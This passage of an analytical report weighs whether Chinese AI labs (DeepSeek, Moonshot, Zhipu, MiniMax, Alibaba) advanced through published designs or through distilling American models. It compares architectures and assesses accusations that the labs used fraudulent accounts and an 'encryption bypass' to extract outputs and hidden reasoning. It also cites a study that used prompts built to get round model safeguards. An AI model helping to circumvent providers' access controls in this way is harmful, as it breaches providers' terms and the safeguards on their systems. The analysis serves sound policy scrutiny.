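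However, these estimates have wide margins of error, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion from. The figures also don't show what the experiments were for. A lab trying to reproduce a rival's method from rumours and hints has to run many experiments too, as the Soviet physicists did even with a detailed description of the American bomb.

### The same data in different designs

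The main objection is that labs with different designs may have trained on the same American model's answers. This objection also applied to the reasoning models of early 2025. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives the exact dimensions of the model's attention layers but describes its 14.8 trillion tokens of training text only in general terms. According to the report, an internal version of R1 generated the fine-tuning examples for reasoning, and the older DeepSeek-V2.5 generated most of the others, which people checked. Outsiders can't verify the source of these examples from the weights.

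DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the first three labs Anthropic accused, developed latent attention, GRPO, QK-Clip, KDA and CISPO between them. If the accusations are true, original engineering does not show that a lab avoids using other companies' models.

Most of these inventions also save computing power but don't give the model any particular knowledge or skill. Latent and linear attention let a model process long texts with less computing power, which matters a great deal to labs that are short of it, but the model still has to learn from good examples and practice tasks. Moonshot says that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and attributes this to better data and training recipes as well as the new design. It doesn't say how much each contributed.

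Another objection is that American labs may have had the same ideas first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish little about how they build their best models, so the first lab to describe a method publicly may not have been the first to find it. Some of these ideas could have reached China through conversations or new recruits. A hint that Muon works at scale, or that GRPO's ratios cause trouble, would have saved a lab months without leaving a trace in its reports.

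Secret information from American labs can't be ruled out as a source, but it fits some of the evidence poorly. Good inside information should have led the Chinese labs to the same answers and helped them avoid expensive mistakes, yet they disagreed with one another and made such mistakes. Much of what they borrowed was public, including Muon, Gated DeltaNet and the early form of shared experts. Secret American sources therefore probably made at most a modest difference to model design.

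## DeepSeek's published designs as a common starting point

Several of the labs built on DeepSeek's designs and say so in their reports. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models along with detailed descriptions, so outsiders can compare each setting of a later model with the same setting in a DeepSeek model. The more the labs have in common, the fewer of their successes we can count as independent.

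### Kimi K2 beside DeepSeek-V3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, about six and a half months after DeepSeek-V3. *Kimi K2* compares the two designs line by line. Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer who helped get the model running for users, gave further reasons for the design choices in a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot's reason for the change |
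|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 | – |
| Attention | Latent | Latent | – |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | Less computation on long texts |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 | Lower prediction error for the same computation |
| Experts used per token | 8, plus 1 shared | 8, plus 1 shared | – |
| Opening layers without experts | 3 | 1 | Only the first layer had badly unbalanced routing |
| Experts sorted into groups | Yes | No | Little use when the experts are spread over many chips |
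| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | Follows from the extra experts |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | Follows mainly from the fewer heads |

Before training K2, Moonshot tested many alternative designs. According to Liu, some matched DeepSeek-V3's design but none beat it. K2 already involved two risks, a new optimiser and a much larger model, and the company saw no point in adding an unproven design just to be different. Moonshot also had a small budget, so K2 had to cost about as little to train and run as DeepSeek-V3. It therefore kept DeepSeek-V3's whole structure and adjusted only four settings.

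Moonshot based the number of experts in K2 on its own measurements. It defined sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. This ratio is 32 for DeepSeek-V3 and 48 for K2. In small experiments with the number of active parameters held constant, a model with a sparsity of 32 needed 1.15 times as much computation as one with a sparsity of 48 to reach the same prediction error, and a model with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much.

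The extra experts made the model more expensive to run, because each chip has to read more weights from memory for every token. Moonshot made up for this by halving the attention heads. Liu calculated that, with the experts spread over 128 chips, each chip reads about 7.5 gigabytes of expert weights for DeepSeek-V3 and 10 gigabytes for K2. Halving the heads saves each chip about 5 gigabytes of attention weights, twice what the extra experts add.

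Moonshot then kept this design for about a year. SemiAnalysis notes that Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code all have the same architecture, with 61 layers, latent attention and 384 experts. On Epoch AI's index, K2 Thinking scored 146 in November 2025, and K2.6 scored 152 the following April. DeepSeek's design gave Moonshot a good starting point, but this later improvement must have come from training, because the design of the language network didn't change.

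### Latent and sparse attention at Zhipu

Zhipu took longer to adopt DeepSeek's attention designs. Its GLM-4.5 model, released in July 2025, used grouped-query attention. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the move to latent attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small network selects the earlier tokens that each new token attends to.

When Zhipu trained its models with Muon, latent attention at first scored below grouped-query attention on all four benchmarks in its tests. On a programming test, latent attention scored 33.5% and grouped-query attention 38.5%. Zhipu solved most of the problem by splitting the large attention matrices into one piece per head and applying Muon to each piece separately, which raised latent attention's programming score to 36.7%.

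This change also kept the attention scores from growing out of control, so Zhipu didn't need Moonshot's QK-Clip. Both labs had problems when they combined Muon with DeepSeek's latent attention, which they solved in different ways. Kimi K3 later used an optimiser called Per-Head Muon, which, judging by its name, is similar to Zhipu's.

Zhipu also cut the number of attention heads by a third and made each one wider. The final version of latent attention matched grouped-query attention on one of the four tests and scored up to two points lower on the others. Latent attention therefore didn't make the model more capable, but it let the model store 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 2,048.

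Zhipu compared several ways to reduce the computation that attention requires on long texts. For each method, it converted half the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model and tested how well the model found details in a text of 128,000 tokens. The unmodified model scored 75.3%. The score fell by 30 points with a simple sliding window, by 11 with Gated DeltaNet (the linear method that Alibaba uses), and by 6 with the best method in the comparison. When Zhipu applied DeepSeek's sparse attention to every layer of another of its models, that model's score fell by only 0.35 points.

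*GLM-5* calls DeepSeek's method lossless, which is a slight exaggeration. The sparse version of GLM-5's base model scored six points higher than the original on one of two other long-text benchmarks and three points lower on the other. The alternatives started from a different model, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough that DeepSeek's method was a reasonable choice.

Adding DeepSeek's method also took little extra training. Zhipu converted its nearly finished base model with 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 28.5 trillion it used in total. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion for its own conversion. Zhipu released the resulting model, GLM-5, ten weeks after DeepSeek-V3.2 and four and a half months after the experimental version that introduced the method. When one lab can adopt another's invention this quickly, we should expect their models to improve at about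 the same time.

Other labs also used DeepSeek's designs. The food-delivery company Meituan adopted latent attention for its LongCat models in September 2025, and Moonshot used sparse attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

However, most labs didn't adopt DeepSeek's attention designs. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Alibaba researchers, classified 58 model releases and found that attention designs were becoming more varied. It also examined eleven leading open-weight models in September 2026. Of the nine from developers other than DeepSeek, only three used DeepSeek's latent or sparse attention, and all three were from Zhipu and Moonshot.

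### Training methods and software

The other Chinese labs copied DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, less closely, modifying it or keeping only parts of it. The French company Mistral also used a modified GRPO for its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025.

In February 2025 DeepSeek released much of the software it uses to train and run its models. DeepEP moves data between chips that hold different experts, DeepGEMM multiplies matrices at low precision, and FlashMLA speeds up latent attention on Nvidia's chips. EPLB computes which busy experts to duplicate and where to put the copies. A few days later, DeepSeek published an overview of the whole system that serves V3 and R1.

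Liu says Moonshot's method of dividing experts and user requests among chips came from DeepSeek's technical report and this overview. Moonshot dropped DeepSeek's grouping of experts partly because duplicating and moving busy experts balances the load better. Because K2 has nearly the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, programs written to run one need few changes to run the other. This saved Moonshot engineering work that a comparison of model settings doesn't capture.

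### What DeepSeek took from earlier work

DeepSeek's first large language model, which it described in January 2024, mostly followed the layer design of Meta's Llama but used more layers and a different learning rate schedule. Llama used rotation to mark token positions, a method that the Chinese researcher Jianlin Su and colleagues had published in 2021.

The mixture of experts also predates DeepSeek, and Li traces the idea to a 1991 paper. Google researchers later built networks that ran only a few experts for each input, and trained one, a multilingual model with more than 600 billion parameters, on 2,048 chips. In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral, a widely used open-weight model with eight large experts per layer. DeepSeek's main contributions were to divide the experts into many small ones and to make this work at scale. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka describes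 a resurgence of the approach and notes that many other recent models use it.

Another technique passed from Meta to DeepSeek and then to Zhipu. Meta researchers had trained models to predict several tokens at once, and DeepSeek-V3 used a version of this method to generate text faster. The model drafts a few tokens ahead, then checks them together and keeps those it would have generated one at a time. Zhipu changed the training so that the model kept more of the drafted tokens. On Zhipu's private test prompts, its GLM-5 model kept an average of 2.76 tokens per check, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

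### Borrowing in other directions

Chinese labs also borrow from Moonshot. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, has 34 layers that use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and 11 that use DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. It also uses DeepSeek V4's method of carrying information between layers in four parallel streams. Kimi Delta Attention is a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, which had done badly in Zhipu's earlier tests.

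DeepSeek may have learned from its followers too. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, both released in June 2026, reduce computation by reusing one layer's selection of tokens in later layers. Tan and colleagues found the same kind of reuse in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released that September. DeepSeek could have borrowed the idea, since its model came out later, but it could also have developed it independently.

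Some Chinese labs also build directly on one another's weights and outputs. DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, four based on Qwen and two on Llama, trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. R1's licence explicitly allows other developers to train on its outputs. Moonshot's Kimi-Dev, a programming model released in June 2025, started from one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Labs seldom list all the models and outputs they build on, so it is hard to tell how common this practice is. Training on another model's outputs may also pass on American material indirectly, if that model had learned from an American one.

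American companies use Chinese models in the same ways. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. That July, Nvidia released reasoning models it had made by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs.

Developers outside China have also used Chinese designs to build new models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models from Abu Dhabi, unrelated to Kimi K2. The developers took the depth, width and attention heads of three of their models from Qwen3 and followed DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design in the two largest. As in DeepSeek-V3, the first three layers of these two models use ordinary feed-forward networks instead of experts.

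The table shows where some of these designs came from.

| Design or method | First published by | Later users |
|---|---|---|
| Marking positions by rotation | Su and colleagues, China, 2021 | Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Meta, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 |
| Many small experts | DeepSeek, 2024 | Qwen3, Kimi K2, K2-Horizon |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | Kimi K2 and K3, LongCat-Flash, GLM-5 |
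| GRPO | DeepSeek, 2024 | GLM-4.5, Magistral |
| Muon | Keller Jordan, United States, 2024 | Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | MIT and Nvidia, 2024 | Qwen3-Next |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, 2025 | GLM-5, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash |

### How much the sharing lowers the count

In the earlier worked example, each independent success was three times as likely under domestic capacity as under theft, so five successes gave a ratio of 3⁵, or 243. If Moonshot and Zhipu succeeded only because DeepSeek had, they add no evidence of their own, and the three remaining successes give a ratio of 3³, or 27. Also leaving out MiniMax, whose record is weaker, reduces it to 9.

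This assumption is harsh, because Moonshot and Zhipu had to make DeepSeek's designs work with a different optimiser and trained their models on their own data. The right figure is therefore probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

The lower ratio still favours domestic capacity, because adopting a published design isn't illicit and most of the inventions in question came from China. If DeepSeek had stolen a design and then published it, its followers would have succeeded just the same, so we need evidence about DeepSeek itself to judge whether it was honest.

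Domestic capacity is more concentrated in that case, but many Chinese teams still seem to have the rare ability to take a published design, find its weak points and train a very large model with it.

### Why open designs aren't enough

DeepSeek's papers and weights are available to developers everywhere. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* describes its design as similar to DeepSeek-V3's but with fewer, larger experts, and NVIDIA lists 128 experts per layer, half as many as in DeepSeek-R1. ApX, a website that collects model specifications, lists 61 layers, 128 attention heads and a compressed summary of 512 numbers per token, all the same as in DeepSeek-V3. Many other values would have worked, so if the ApX listing is accurate, Mistral almost certainly started from DeepSeek's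 design.

A general resemblance is much weaker evidence that a lab started from DeepSeek's design. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also combines a mixture of experts with layers like DeepSeek-V3's, but it uses grouped-query attention and fewer, larger experts. Meta could have arrived at that combination from its own earlier models and Google's work.

Access to the same designs didn't lead to the same results everywhere. Ten of the eleven leading open-weight models in Tan and colleagues' survey are Chinese. The exception is K2-Horizon's largest model, and none is from Mistral. The comparison leaves out closed models, which most leading American labs sell, so it is weak evidence about American labs. But it shows that a lab needs more than a good public design. National differences in money, computing power and the number of labs that try must account for some of the gap.

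DeepSeek's designs may also have been especially useful in China. DeepSeek built V3 for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the first export controls, with slower connections between chips. *Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot also trained on H800s, so it could use a design that DeepSeek had already fitted to the same hardware. But DeepSeek's choice of attention heads suited the H800 and not other chips, so Zhipu changed them, and it adapted GLM-5 to run on seven kinds of Chinese chip.

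The timing also counts against an explanation based on DeepSeek alone. Alibaba had been releasing Qwen models since 2023, and Qwen2.5, which came out three months before DeepSeek-V3, was already among the strongest open-weight families. Alibaba later adopted small experts, but it has never used latent attention in its main models. Qwen's early strength must have come mostly from other sources, such as Alibaba's own staff, data and cloud business, or ones it shared with other labs.

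Zhipu also came close to the frontier before it adopted DeepSeek's attention designs. GLM-4.7, which still used grouped-query attention, scored 145 on Epoch's index in December 2025. Seven weeks later, GLM-5 scored 147 with latent and sparse attention and twice as many parameters. The two-point difference is within the margin of error. However, Zhipu had already used DeepSeek's method for balancing the load among experts in GLM-4.5.

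## Evidence that Chinese labs trained on American models' outputs

DeepSeek's published designs are a lawful link between the labs. The outputs of American models may be another, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government say the labs collected them in breach of the companies' terms. The accusations now cover all five labs, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The US government's fullest statement also contains dates that can't be right.

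### The accusations

OpenAI was the first to complain. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Google complained the same month about an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

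On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 10 June it wrote to two senators about Alibaba. Euronext reports that the letter described over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

On 23 April, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argues that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July, he made an accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3.

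On 8 September the NSA (America's signals intelligence agency), CISA (its civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI published the most detailed official account, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused the five labs and a sixth, StepFun, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

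OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which said that outsiders had extracted its models' hidden reasoning without breaking into the company's systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot.

The table lists the main accusations by lab. A dash marks a detail missing from the reports of an accusation, so a company with a dash in the last column may still have responded elsewhere.

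| Lab | Accuser, date | Alleged scale | Models and skills targeted | Basis given | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | OpenAI, Feb 2026 | – | American models | Code that employees wrote | Had said in 2025 that R1 did not copy OpenAI's reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Claude: reasoning, grading | Request data traced to specific researchers | – |
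| DeepSeek | NSA, CISA and FBI, Sep 2026 | – | 12 Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | – | – |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Claude: agents, coding, vision | Request data matching senior staff's public profiles | – |
| Moonshot | White House, Jul 2026 | – | Claude Fable 5 and other models | – | Denied it and credited its own advances |
| Moonshot | NSA, CISA and FBI, Sep 2026 | – | 18 listed names, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | – | – |
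| Moonshot | OpenAI, Sep 2026 | 16,000 prompts in two days, Moonshot's share unclear | OpenAI models' hidden reasoning | No technical evidence published | – |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Claude: coding agents, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, product timing | – |
| MiniMax | NSA, CISA and FBI, Sep 2026 | – | Claude and Gemini, for M2 | – | – |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, Jun 2026 | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Claude: agents, software engineering, long tasks | – | No immediate comment |
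| Alibaba | NSA, CISA and FBI, Sep 2026 | – | Claude and GPT-5, for Qwen | – | – |
| StepFun | NSA, CISA and FBI, Sep 2026 | – | Claude and GPT-5 models, for Step 4 | – | – |
| Z.ai | NSA, CISA and FBI, Sep 2026 | Billions of tokens | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – |

The accusations have continued. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes reports that both labs turned to copying OpenAI's new model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

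### How strong the attributions are

Anthropic's February account is the most specific. The company says it used request data to identify individuals at two of the labs, and that other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic didn't publish the data, so outsiders can't check the identifications or the counts.

Tracing an account to a lab's employee doesn't show what the employee did with the answers. The employee may have been writing software or comparing Claude with the lab's own model, though even these uses would break Anthropic's terms, because it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. If a comparison uses a test of 500 programming tasks and the model needs 50 exchanges for each, one run takes 25,000 exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover only six runs, but MiniMax's 13 million would cover 520, far more testing than any lab is likely to need.

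The content of the requests is better evidence than their number. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a fixed list of criteria, which is useful for training another model but an unusual way to test Claude. Anthropic also says the campaigns repeated variations of narrow prompts tens of thousands of times. MiniMax is the strongest case, because Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model in question, and its timing matched MiniMax's public plans.

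OpenAI's case against Moonshot is much weaker. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming the company and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also wasn't sure that all the activity was related. It gave a count for only two days, 24 and 25 July, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts, an average of four each. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the busiest part of the campaign came too late to help train that model, though it could have helped with October's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

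The accusers aren't fully independent of one another either. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the agencies' investigation. Some details in the advisory, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's account. The agencies add claims about Gemini and Grok, which Anthropic could not have observed on its own service, but the advisory is still not a wholly separate confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

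Some evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own accounts of their work, so it doesn't depend on an American company's interpretation of its logs. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in which Reuters found military researchers who had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. One example, which SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats, is a cyberwarfare unit of the Chinese army that distilled GPT-3.5. This evidence concerns organisations other than the five labs, but it shows that the practice was common enough for people to write about it openly. A later Reuters review of more than 300 documents, which AsiaOne also carried, supports the same conclusion.

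### What the agencies mean by "core"

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six firms' strategy. But heavy use doesn't show how much a lab gained. The agencies say that distillation brings "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs, but not how many months or dollars it saves. They also don't offer the comparison of results with and without distillation that CNAS described.

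The claim is also hard to reconcile with the labs' records of their own experiments. "Core" might fairly describe how the firms get some kinds of data, but applying it to how they build models in general goes well beyond the evidence in the advisory.

The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them. This matters because a state that organised the campaigns could have passed the data to every lab, while firms acting alone would each have had to collect their own.

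The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the price of the distilled data. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no cost estimate of their own. DeepSeek had never presented the figure as its full cost.

### Dates that don't fit

The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve didn't exist when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 the next month.

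DeepSeek released later versions under the same names, updating V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then releasing V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. For each American model, the table lists the first version in either line released after it.

| American model | Public release | First later version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
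| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3 update, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 16 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

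The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't names of OpenAI models. The agencies probably mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, although the first could be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024. Therefore, at most three of the twelve models could have helped train the original R1.

Later versions explain part of the list. The May update of R1 could have been trained on outputs from eight of the models, though Claude Sonnet 4 had been out for less than a week. V3.2 could have been trained on outputs from all twelve. But no version of R1 could have learned from GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because DeepSeek replaced the R1 line with V3.1 in August. No one could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 either. Elsewhere in the advisory, the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", so they don't seem to have meant only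 the later versions.

The other lists have similar faults. Gemini 3 Pro appears among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out three weeks earlier, so the agencies must mean a later version such as M2.1. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same image generator. It also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, more than a year before the alleged campaign began in mid-2025. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Training on its outputs is distillation, but it's hard to see how it would be unauthorised.

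These mistakes make the agencies' lists unreliable evidence of what went into any particular model, but don't show that the accusations are false. The agencies may have had a good record of the models each lab used over a year or more, and then carelessly matched those models to the lab's best-known products.

Some of the labs' progress came before the distillation attributed to them. Alibaba's Qwen3 was close to the frontier in July 2025, but the agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, and Anthropic dates the campaign it detected to the spring of 2026. SecureWorld reports that Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 came out on 24 April 2026, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.1, so neither model can account for the scores Z.ai had reached by then. MiniMax released M1 in June 2025, several months before the period the agencies give for its campaign.

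For these three labs, the earliest dates given in the accusations fall after the release of the models that first got them noticed. But the agencies say in general terms that all six firms had been distilling since at least late 2024, and earlier campaigns may have escaped detection. The published details are stronger evidence that distillation helped the labs keep up than that it helped them catch up in the first place.

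### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

Some Chinese models have identified themselves as other models. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a test in which DeepSeek-V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers. People have posted many similar examples, including some in which models from Chinese labs call themselves Claude.

A model may misidentify itself because it was trained on another model's answers. If those answers include "I am ChatGPT, made by OpenAI" and the developer doesn't filter that out, the model may learn to give the same reply. But the web also contains enormous amounts of text copied from ChatGPT, so a model trained on web text may give the most familiar name even if its developer never sent a request to OpenAI. Google's Gemini once called itself Baidu's chatbot when users asked in Chinese, and few people would conclude that Google had built it from Baidu's outputs.

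In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and electronic books. It said some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately including such answers in the late stage of pretraining, and told the journal's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. The latter statement contradicts the agencies' claim that DeepSeek used distilled data for R1. Neither side has published its data.

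A lab can also pick up a good deal of OpenAI's style innocently, by training on public datasets. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) mentions Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models that American universities built with GPT outputs. Alpaca's 52,000 examples have been free to download since 2023, and many other collections of chatbot answers followed.

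A model identifying itself as another developer's model is weak evidence of unauthorised distillation. A correct name is no evidence against distillation, because a developer can teach a model its name with a small amount of fine-tuning.

### Studies of similarity between models

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of models from 2024. The first used prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards and counted the answers that contradicted the facts about who made the model. Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most such answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave almost none.

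In the second test, another model rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how closely each model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o. Qwen-Max scored 4.2, about the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.1. Doubao scored 3.7 and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 3.6. All three Chinese developers had access to the same Chinese and English web, so Doubao's lower score makes the web a less complete explanation for the other two models' resemblance to GPT-4o. But the developers may have filtered their data differently. Two models can also give similar answers to a mathematics problem because both are right.

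*Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) is a study from Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. The researchers trained three programs to recognise text by Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and accepted a result only if all three agreed. The programs attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI's models. They did not agree on a source for 99.3% of the texts from Microsoft's phi-4 or for any of the texts from xAI's Grok-1.

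The programs' result for phi-4 weakens their evidence against DeepSeek. Microsoft has said that it trained phi-4 on large amounts of synthetic data with GPT-4 as the teacher, yet the programs failed to detect that phi-4 had learned from OpenAI's outputs. If they can miss such a clear case, they are measuring style, which depends on much more than whether one model learned from another. A developer can change a model's style after distillation, and two developers can arrive at similar styles by rewarding the same kinds of answer.

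In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a program that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek) had written a text. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. When they fine-tuned two different base models on the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, the two became much harder to distinguish. This suggests that DeepSeek's model didn't simply reproduce ChatGPT's style. DeepSeek could still have used distillation for narrower tasks such as coding, which the study's general questions would hardly reveal.

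A change over time is more informative than similarity at one moment. The Australian developer Sam Paech arranges models in a family tree based on the words and phrases each one overuses. The January version of DeepSeek's R1 sat near OpenAI's models, but the May update sat close to Google's Gemini. Paech concluded that DeepSeek had probably switched to training on Gemini's outputs. Gemini answers on the web are unlikely to explain the change, because Gemini 2.5 had been public for only about two months, too short a time for its answers to have spread widely. The agencies later listed Gemini 2.5 Pro among DeepSeek's sources, which is consistent with Paech's conclusion. This is still evidence from style, though, and DeepSeek might have changed its fine-tuning for other reasons.

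Together, the studies make it fairly likely that some Chinese models were trained on American models' outputs, directly or indirectly. They don't show whether any lab violated terms of service to get those outputs.

### What China and other critics say

China's foreign ministry called the April memo "slander", according to 4o4 AI. After the September advisory, the Ministry of Commerce said the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the ministry also called distillation a common and neutral technique. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies.

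The article's claim that the agencies provided no evidence is too strong, because they gave model names, periods and methods. But they published nothing an outsider could use to test the claims about each lab. The argument that distillation is common practice doesn't rebut the accusation that the labs used false accounts and broke terms of use.

According to AskFuzz's summary of a Reuters report, Moonshot rejected the White House's claim about Kimi K3 and credited its own technical advances. Fudan University argues more broadly that distillation can't transfer a network's architecture or efficiency. This is true, but it mostly concerns things that nobody says the labs took by distillation.

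Critics in America have raised the double standard too. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out the irony that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data without permission. Fudan University cites Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026. Developers found that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor had not mentioned at launch. But Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's outputs. Hypocrisy would make the American companies less deserving of sympathy, but it isn't evidence about where the Chinese labs got their training data.

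American companies also disagree about what the government should do. In a letter published on 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive and co-signers Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers to distinguish legitimate model development from unauthorised data collection, and called for targeted legal and commercial remedies. A Chinese intellectual property specialist quoted by Caixin Global says the accusers have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would have let both sides demand documents and question witnesses, which may be the only way to establish what the labs trained on.

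### The same teachers for every lab

There is good evidence that MiniMax used Claude on a large scale to improve its models, and fairly good evidence that Moonshot did. Anthropic's count for Alibaba is the largest, but the public knows less about the basis for it. DeepSeek's count is small, though its requests to grade answers and the shift in R1's style both suggest distillation. For Z.ai and StepFun, the only evidence is the agencies' claim, made in a document with many errors. Still, most of the five labs likely trained on some American models' outputs, and quite possibly all of them did.

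The accusations against all six firms involve Claude, and those against every firm except MiniMax also involve OpenAI's models. If the accusations are broadly right, the labs used the same method and learned from the same few models, and the premise that illicit transfer would help only one or two firms is false. That premise was already doubtful because access was so cheap.

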